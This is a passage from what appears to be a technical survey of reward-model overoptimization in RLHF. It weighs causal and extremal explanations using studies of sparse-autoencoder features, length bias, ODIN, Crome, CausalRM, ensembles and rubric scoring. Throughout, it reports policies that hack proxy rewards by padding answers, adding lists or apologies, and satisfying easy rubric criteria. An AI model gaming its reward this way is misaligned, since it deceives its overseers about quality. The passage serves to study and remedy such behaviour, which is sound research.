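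Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly measured whether a solution was complete. Unfinished solutions are usually worse, so completeness may deserve some reward, but it isn't the property named in the label. They studied a language model rather than a reward model and did no ablations. Still, a probe trained to recognize overoptimized responses could just as easily be detecting length.

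### Reading the weights

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features. They cut off a Llama-3 model at half its depth, added a sparse autoencoder there, and trained one weight per feature on preference comparisons. The design did not reduce accuracy. Their 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter reward model scored 71.8.

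They then multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other answers. This shows that the reward depends on the feature, but in SARM, scaling any active feature's nonzero weight must change the score. The more informative result is that this feature was rarely active on other answers.

The feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature as ethical considerations, but one of its three printed examples is a polite offer to answer further questions. If the feature partly detects such closing lines, a policy could earn reward by adding them to every response.

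In *SAFER* (2026), Shi, Xie and colleagues looked for safety features in ordinary reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They ranked features by how much each feature's strength differed between preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32. They used these features to find the comparisons with the sharpest safety contrast, rather than ablating them, then reversed the labels on some of those comparisons and trained new reward models.

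Reversing 5% of the labels this way lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's safety score from 94.9 to 75.1, while its general chat score stayed at about 90. Reversing a random 5% left the safety score at 93.9. The features evidently picked out the comparisons from which the model learned about safety. This is good evidence that the model represented something relevant, but it doesn't show that the finished model used those 32 features to compute its score.

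The feature names should be interpreted carefully here too. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, yet by Shi and colleagues' measure it was stronger in the preferred responses. Perhaps safe responses often mention the harm when refusing to help with it.

Neither team optimized a policy against its reward model, so their results favour neither explanation of overoptimization.

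### Removing features that accompany bad answers

Several papers call a response "hacked" when it scores highly but is bad. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied hacked steps in mathematics, using reward models that score a solution one step at a time. One step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5 scored 0.973 out of 1.

Their diagnosis is explicitly causal. Some stylistic feature Z, such as a stock phrase or the length of a step, affects both how solutions look and how annotators label them, so the reward model learns to reward Z itself. To find such features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the reward models' activations from more than 190,000 steps and kept the features whose average strength differed clearly between hacked steps and all others.

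To correct a score, they set the suspect feature to each of its usual values in turn, recomputed the score each time, and averaged the results according to how common each value was:

adjusted score = Σ (score with Z set to z) · P(Z = z).

If Z simply adds to the score, this amounts to fixing Z at a typical level for every step, so Z can no longer raise one step's score relative to another's.

The adjustment lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the others. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Using the corrected scores to guide the search for solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems.

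This favours the causal explanation. The reward depended on the features, but final answers, which were judged by a measure outside the reward model, were more often correct without them. The search also kept only the four best partial solutions at a time, which is light optimization, so the failure didn't require extreme values.

The selection of features is questionable, though, because hacked steps have high scores by definition, while the other steps include low-scoring ones. A feature that responds to clear writing and rightly raises the scores of correct steps could therefore pass the test too. Comparing hacked steps with correct steps of equal score would have avoided this. Some labels may also be wrong. One printed example of a hacked solution, to a problem about the roots of a cubic, has the right signs throughout and reaches the correct answer, −256.

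Beigi and colleagues went further and optimized policies again after removing the suspect features. They reconstructed a reward from the optimized policy's behaviour instead of examining the original reward model. They trained a network to pick out the optimized policy's response from a set that also included four responses from the base policy. As in DPO, the reward can be inferred from an ideal policy's probabilities, so a network that does this well has in effect recovered the reward. In tests with known reward models, the rank correlation between reconstructed and true scores was 0.81 to 0.89.

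Researchers decomposed the reconstructed reward with a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's contribution on known hacked responses with its usual contribution. They counted a feature as suspect if it raised the score of hacked responses and its contribution was more than two standard deviations above normal. They found 22 such features in a test of length bias, covering verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists, and 19 in a test of excessive refusals.

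In a third test, which had a separate gold reward, they compared several ways of training the policy.

| Training | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Original proxy with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 |
| Reconstructed reward without the suspect features | 4.21 | 0.62 |
| Reconstructed reward with a penalty on the suspect features | 4.38 | 0.41 |

Removing the suspect features did better than holding back optimization, which again favours the causal explanation. If the features had been useful in moderation, the two approaches should have done about equally well. The support is modest, because the table includes only one strength of KL penalty and the policies in the last two rows had extra training.

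The method for choosing features doesn't favour either explanation, because a feature that helps at first and hurts in excess would also be unusually strong in hacked responses.

A reward reconstructed from behaviour can also give weight to habits that earned nothing under the original reward. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents earned 0.02 points for each message they sent during certain phases of a task, and late in training they began sending duplicate messages. They also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Both habits distinguish the trained agents from the untrained ones, so a network trained to make that distinction could treat both as rewarded.

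### Unfamiliar activations

Other studies test whether overoptimized responses produce activations unlike those of normal responses. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a paper on the R2M method, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) sorted a policy's responses by hand into hacked and normal, eight of each for a given prompt. They fed these to a language model, averaged its last-layer activations over each response, and measured how similar the averages were, with 1 meaning the same direction. Similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups.

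This is weaker evidence for the extremal explanation than it first appears. The hacked responses look like a different kind of text, but the activations came from the policy, not the reward model, and the comparison didn't include the reward model's training data. The gap could also arise just because the hacked responses were longer or more repetitive.

Another case in the same paper supports the causal explanation instead, because the reward model favored apologies before policy optimization began. It had learned during its own training to give high scores to responses that contained them, and the policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. However, Huang and colleagues don't report whether an apology ever improved an answer.

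Better evidence of unfamiliarity comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained a reward model with a narrow internal layer that keeps information about the preference label and discards as much else as possible. They then measured how far each response lay from the base policy's responses in that layer, using the Mahalanobis distance:

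D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the response's position, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the base policy's responses. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the base policy's responses are expected to lie that far out.

Across four language models and 15 data sets, hacked responses were consistently outliers and normal responses from the optimized policies mostly weren't. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, used a related index that jumped abruptly when the outliers appeared. This late, sudden change fits the extremal explanation. But in the same paper, outliers and overoptimized responses were only weakly related in reward models without the narrow layer. Miao and colleagues also attribute the failure to spurious features such as length, which is the causal explanation.

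### Why neither sign is decisive

A feature that already had weight before optimization seems to fit the causal explanation. Unfamiliar activations that appear only late in optimization seem to fit the extremal one, but a single run can easily show both.

In most of the experiments described so far, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Any feature with a weight in the reward model's last layer therefore had that weight from the start, including features that do help in moderate amounts. Unfamiliar activations show only that the policy has moved away from its starting point, which will happen under strong optimization whatever the reward model relies on.

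The earlier Model 2 (length helps, then hurts) and Model 3 (length never helps and can hurt) illustrate this. Suppose the reward model's only internal feature is length. The table describes an ideal KL-penalized policy, with length measured in standard deviations.

| | Base policy | Peak (3.1 nats) | Past the peak (8 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of the length feature | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
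| Proxy reward lost when the feature is reset to its base average | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Share of responses that are outliers | 1% | 47% | 92% |
| Change in gold reward when an editor cuts answers back to base length, Model 2 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.8 |
| The same edit, Model 3 | 0 | +1.25 | +3.2 |

The first three rows are the same for both models and also for Model 1, in which length has no effect and gold reward never falls, so even a large share of outliers doesn't prove that quality has dropped. Only the rows that use gold reward distinguish between the explanations.

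Real reward models aren't linear before the last layer, so a feature may affect the score only in unusual text. When a feature starts to affect the score during optimization can therefore be informative. If ablating it doesn't change the scores of ordinary responses but lowers the scores of responses from late in optimization, the reward model probably never learned to rely on it as a sign of quality. That would favour the extremal explanation. The ablation could mislead, though, if another feature carries the same information and hides the effect, or if the altered activations are unlike those the later layers were trained on.

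### Following the same features past the peak

A better test would follow one set of features through a whole optimization run. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features, and proposes monitoring such features during policy optimization as future work. Nagilla and colleagues also leave tracking features across checkpoints to future work. Beigi and colleagues examine only finished policies, and their method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to start.

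Researchers would train the autoencoder before optimization starts, on the reward model's activations for its training comparisons and for the base policy's responses, and then freeze both the autoencoder and the reward model. Any change in the features during optimization would then come from the text. Using the policy's activations would not allow this inference, because Huang and colleagues found that a policy's activations for the same response changed markedly over training.

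The experimenters would save the policy at the same four points as in the editing experiment from the previous section. At each point they would calculate how much of the gain in proxy reward each feature accounts for. In the last layer, this is the feature's weight times the change in its average strength. They would also record how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. If the reconstruction gets much worse, the responses contain something missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, and a list of known features would not include it.

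Next, the researchers would ablate the leading features to check that the reward depends on them in both early and late responses. Without this step, they could mistake a habit like the duplicate diary entries for a cause of high reward. Finally, they would edit the same features in the text and measure gold reward.

If one group of features drives the proxy from the first checkpoint to the last, the activations can't show whether those features ever helped. Finding out requires editing ordinary responses, as in the dose-response test.

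If new features instead become dominant near the peak, the researchers could look for them in the reward model's training comparisons. If the features are rare there, the reward model is extrapolating to unfamiliar text, which is closer to the extremal explanation. The causal explanation fits better if the features are common there and usually accompany the preferred response, but adding them to ordinary text doesn't raise gold reward. This is true even though the features became prominent only late in the run.

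## Retraining without the suspect feature, or on wider data

The causal and extremal explanations call for different remedies, so trying a remedy can help test which explanation is right. Retraining the reward model without the suspect feature should prevent the fall if the causal explanation is right. If the extremal explanation is right, adding training data from the extremes or scoring unfamiliar responses cautiously should delay it. Tien and colleagues saw this difference in robot tasks, where removing irrelevant inputs helped in Reacher but not in Feeding.

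Both kinds of remedy have worked to some extent on language models, so the success of either is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems.

### How removing a useful feature can look like a success

In Model 2, only length affects gold reward. It helps at first and then hurts, and gold reward peaks at 3.1 nats. Suppose a developer hides length from the reward model, which then scores the writer's knowledge instead. Knowledge has a correlation of 0.6 with length, so optimization still makes answers longer, but more slowly. Gold reward now peaks at 8.7 nats, at the same height as before. A developer who stopped measuring at 8 nats would see no fall and might wrongly conclude that length had never mattered.

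The start of the curve is more informative. At 0.5 nats, hiding length lowers the gain in gold reward from 0.80 to 0.53 in Model 2. In Model 3, where knowledge helps and length doesn't, hiding length raises the gain to 1.59. Rafailov and colleagues' length correction also lowered the win rate at small KL divergences, as in Model 2, but that may be because their GPT-4 judge rated long summaries higher.

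### Taking length out of the reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) began by asking how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from length. They used three sets of comparisons: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with conversations in which a language model had written deliberately better and worse replies. They grouped responses by length and measured how much the proxy reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total rise happened within groups, and the rest came from longer answers.

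They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two data sets, the length-only policy did one point better than the one trained on the learned reward.

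A further comparison separates selecting long answers from training a policy to write them. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT produced answers that averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained for length wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won 56% of the time. If length merely accompanied good answers, selecting long ones should have worked at least as well as training for length. The judges' preference for length can't explain the result either, since the longer answers won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetition and towards more descriptive answers. Training for length may therefore have added useful content.

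They balanced the training data by length difference to remove length from the reward. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would discard 100 of the first group. The table compares reward models and policies before and after balancing.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
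| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70.0% → 61.9% | 80.0% → 73.1% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | not reported | 257 → 148 | 94 → 82 |
| Win rate of the new policy against the old one | not reported | 57% | 44% |

On Stack, balancing led to shorter answers that the judges liked better, as the causal explanation predicts. On RLCD, balancing hardly weakened the correlation, and the policy got worse. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than guessing, so it had apparently learned almost nothing besides length. These results are also for finished policies, so they don't show whether balancing moved the peak.

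*ODIN* (2024) keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Their sum has to predict the labellers' choices. An added loss pushes all the information about length into the second output:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The researchers then discard r_L and optimize the policy against r_Q alone.

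The correlation between r_Q and length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the published accuracies imply that r_Q still favoured the longer response in about 73% of test pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model and 66% for the human labellers. This may be because the loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, while each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that a reward model has stopped favouring longer responses.

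The most useful evidence in *ODIN* is a study in which eight students compared its policies with policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The policies in each pair gave answers of about the same average length. The students preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested, roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. Since length was matched, the improvement must have come from something else in the answers. It appeared even at about 220 tokens, the model's average length before optimization. This favours the causal explanation, in which rewarding length draws the policy away from content from the start. However, the researchers mostly evaluated two or three checkpoints per run, so there is no full curve to compare.

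### Teaching the reward model what to ignore

Both of these methods require someone to name the suspect feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome that doesn't. The paper's causal graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine the true reward, and spurious ones, such as formatting, which may be correlated with the labellers' choices but don't affect the true reward.

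Crome adds two kinds of training pair. For the first, a language model names the causal attributes that matter for a question and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant any longer, so whatever still distinguishes them should earn nothing. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

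−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], with σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)),

which is smallest when Δ is zero.

Adding ties improved benchmark accuracy over using the rewritten pairs alone. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of teaching the model to ignore features, because the tied pairs contain only existing answers. But a reward model could also satisfy the ties by recognizing irrelevant answers and giving them all the same score, without changing how it scores relevant ones.

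Srivastava and colleagues also ran best-of-n on 2,985 prompts and had GPT-4 compare Crome's choices with those of an ordinary reward model.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties | Crome's share, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

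Crome's lead seems to grow with n only because ties become rarer, presumably since the two models less often pick the same response from a larger set. Crome wins about two thirds of the untied comparisons at every n, and that share should rise if the ordinary model were overoptimizing and Crome were not. Crome looks like a better reward model at every n tested, but the results are little evidence about a fall that may begin beyond 2.5 nats. On a safety test, however, Crome's advantage in resisting harmful requests did grow with n.

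Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, which adds no data. In its causal graph, two hidden factors influence an ordinary reward model's score, although only one should. CausalRM splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into one part for each factor and computes the reward from the "causal" part alone. A second network is trained to predict the labels from the "non-causal" part, while that part is trained to make the prediction fail. A third network is trained to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that neither becomes empty.

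This paper does measure gold reward during reinforcement learning. For mathematics problems, the gold measure is whether the final answer is correct. Accuracy declined to varying degrees during training against the other reward models, but tracked the proxy reward under CausalRM. The table gives results for problems like those in the training data.

| Reward model | Its accuracy on comparisons | Final policy's accuracy on problems |
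|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

CausalRM extends InfoRM, the narrow-layer method from Miao and colleagues described earlier. The two differ by only 4 points in accuracy on comparisons but by 26 points after optimization, so benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for a gold curve.

The improvement is real, but CausalRM's training objective doesn't match its causal graph. If long answers win more often in the data, length helps predict the labels. The objective then moves length into the part that sets the reward, because the other part isn't allowed to predict labels. The comparisons don't identify which predictive features are causal.

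One of the paper's tests makes this more puzzling. Yang and colleagues put a stock opening phrase in front of 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses, then tested reward models on data where the phrase was equally common in both. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy relative to training without the phrase, while CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM evidently relied less on the phrase, even though the phrase predicted the training labels. The limit on how much information its causal part can hold may be responsible, but InfoRM has a similar limit and lost 4.0 points. The researchers didn't optimize a policy against the models trained on the altered data, so the test doesn't link this robustness to the shape of an overoptimization curve.

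### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same purpose. It can lower a response's score when its members score it differently, but it doesn't remove any feature.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trains five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. It tests three ways of combining their scores, which are taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. If four models give a response 3 and the fifth gives it 8, the average and the variance are both 4. Subtracting half the variance leaves 2, so the one high score no longer helps the response.

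A larger reward model served as the gold measure. Under best-of-n, the gold score did not fall with either cautious method up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. It did fall with plain averaging when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

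To see what an ensemble can't detect, write member i's score as

r_i = gold + s + e_i,

where s is an error that all members share and e_i is the member's own. Averaging five members reduces the typical size of independent errors to 45% of what it was but leaves s unchanged. Taking the lowest score also leaves s in place, and the variance doesn't contain s at all. If every member gives a bad response 8, the variance is zero and the ensemble gives it 8 too.

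Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for optimized policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy optimized against the members' expected score, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members. If the expected score equals the gold reward, this limit equals the gold reward of a policy trained on the gold reward directly. Otherwise, the members' shared error remains however large the ensemble.

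An ensemble is therefore an uneven test of the two explanations, because a non-causal feature that correlated with quality in the training data should mislead every member trained on those data. If a cautious ensemble eliminates the fall, as it did under best-of-n, most of the harm probably came from errors that differed between members where the training data didn't determine the score, which is closer to the extremal explanation. This inference is uncertain because members may also differ in how heavily they rely on a non-causal feature. In the grid tasks of Chen and colleagues, some training runs learned the real goal and others learned the misleading one.

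If the fall persists, either explanation could be right, since all members may have learned the same false cue or extended the same real relation too far. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found examples that look like each. For each task and model size, they took five separately pretrained models and fine-tuned each one on comparisons five times, producing 25 reward models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet two with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

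Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. On summaries, according to a still larger reward model, best-of-n choices beat the base policy's output 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only fine-tuning, and 90.0% with one that varied pretraining. But diversity in pretraining isn't always necessary. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three outputs attached to one shared network reached about the same gold reward as three separate models, and both did better than a single model.

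Several failures survived even with varied pretraining:

- **Length of summaries.** Preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning against the ensemble doubled the length.
- **Lists in answers.** About 8% of preferred responses contained a list, and so did about 8% of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, the figure was around 50%.

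The growth in length looks like a weak correlation in the data that optimization amplified, which fits the causal explanation. The lists are harder to explain that way, because labellers showed no overall preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. That is closer to the extremal explanation, although lists could still have accompanied good answers to certain kinds of question. They didn't test whether lists had ever helped by adding or removing them.

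The amount of overoptimization detected also depended on the gold measure. A language model that had never seen the preference data detected more than the larger reward model, which had trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble. A gold model can share s as easily as another ensemble member can.

### New comparisons, and better data at the top

Optimization moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Collecting new comparisons from the optimized policy gives the reward model data on the responses the policy now produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares ways to repeat this retraining in rounds. Restarting from the base policy in every round was the most robust, but it leaves less flexibility in optimization, and no variant eliminated overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*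 (2025) corrects the reward model for the same shift in responses.

Another approach concentrates on the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance after optimization depends on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses rather than its average accuracy. In best-of-n sampling with n = 100, the winner comes from the top 5% of proxy scores 99.4% of the time, so errors among the other 95% hardly matter.

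The responses with the highest scores aren't necessarily the best ones. In Kwa and colleagues' example, mediocre responses that the proxy greatly overrated eventually got the top scores, and perfecting the proxy's accuracy on excellent responses made the outcome worse. The training data therefore also need bad responses that the current proxy scores highly. Best-of-n supplies these automatically if developers label its winners along with other responses.

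Neither approach tests the extremal explanation cleanly, for the reason given earlier about training in rounds. If a reward model that uses only length learns where more length starts to lower gold reward, its score stops rising at 2.5 standard deviations above average length in both Model 2 and Model 3, and gold reward levels off instead of falling.

### Remedies that work for another reason

Fresh comparisons can also break a correlation. Once a policy has learned to pad every answer, its responses include long ones that contain little knowledge. By training on comparisons among these, the reward model learns to separate length from knowledge, which is the remedy for a causal failure. Counterfactual edits such as Crome's rewritten answers are meant to isolate causal attributes, but they also widen the training data by adding unfamiliar text, and making an answer clearer may change its length.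 Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining on edited pairs is ambiguous in the same way.

Singhal and colleagues found a remedy that worked without removing the suspect feature, length, from the policy's output. Besides balancing the Stack data, they tried adding pairs in which an answer to the right question beats a randomly chosen answer to a different one. The new policy won 58% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, about the same as the 57% from balancing. But its answers averaged 256 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy and 148 after balancing. The win rate after balancing is therefore not enough to show that the improvement came from reducing length, since the other remedy did as well without reducing it.

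Some remedies fit neither explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained policies against rubrics, and the policies learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting many easy ones. The paper kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the scores were combined, grouping criteria into dimensions that had to be satisfied together. In medicine and dialogue, this change alone affected whether quality collapsed, but in science the wording mattered too.

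Suppose ten easy criteria are worth one point each and a necessary warning is worth five. An answer that meets every easy criterion but omits the warning gets 10 points, while an answer with the warning and four easy criteria gets 9. If the score requires the warning, the first answer gets zero. If every easy criterion is a real merit at any level, no feature was spurious and no relation broke down. Yet deleting easy criteria would also have helped, and so might dropping them at random, as in *Rubric Dropout*. A developer who tried only deletion could easily conclude that the criteria had never mattered.

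In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort remedies by the mechanism they are supposed to act on. But they combine both explanations of the fall. They argue that optimization moves responses outside the training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. If they are right, either kind of remedy could help by interrupting one part of the process, and its success wouldn't show that the other part was absent.

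### A two-by-two experiment

To separate the effects, an experimenter has to vary the correlation and the range independently, for example by training reward models on four sets of comparisons. Length correlates with knowledge in two of the sets but not in the other two. Within each pair, one set contains only answers of ordinary length, and the other also includes very long ones.

The table gives the predicted gain in gold reward at 8 nats for an ideal KL-penalized policy. The predictions assume that the reward model learns to detect knowledge only if length can't substitute for it, and learns where length becomes harmful only if its training data includes very long answers.

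| Training comparisons | Model 2: length helps, then hurts | Model 3: length brings no benefit and can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lengths, correlation kept | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Very long answers added, correlation kept | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Ordinary lengths, correlation broken | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Very long answers added, correlation broken | 1.45 | 6.1 |

Adding very long answers while keeping the correlation helps equally in both models. Breaking the correlation within the ordinary range helps only in Model 3, so only the second comparison identifies the cause. Existing studies rarely make that comparison because their new data usually change the range and the correlation together.

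A rewriter would break the correlation by lengthening some answers without adding information and adding information to others without lengthening them. To keep the correlation in the wider set, the experimenter would collect very long answers that are also better informed, which may be difficult if answers can keep getting longer after there is no more knowledge to add. Every answer in all four sets should pass through the rewriter, so that its style doesn't distinguish them. The sets should also contain equal numbers of comparisons, labelled by the same gold measure.

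Before optimizing, the experimenter should use double rewrites to check that breaking the correlation changed how the reward model responds to length. ODIN's near-zero correlation shows why an indirect check isn't enough. The experimenter should also train several reward models on each set, since models with the same accuracy can behave very differently under optimization.

Starting with best-of-n would take the least computing. In the ensemble study, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. All the reward models could share one such set of answers and gold scores, so only the proxy scores would need recomputing. Reinforcement learning would need a new policy for every reward model, but it would also test padding, which best-of-n can't do.
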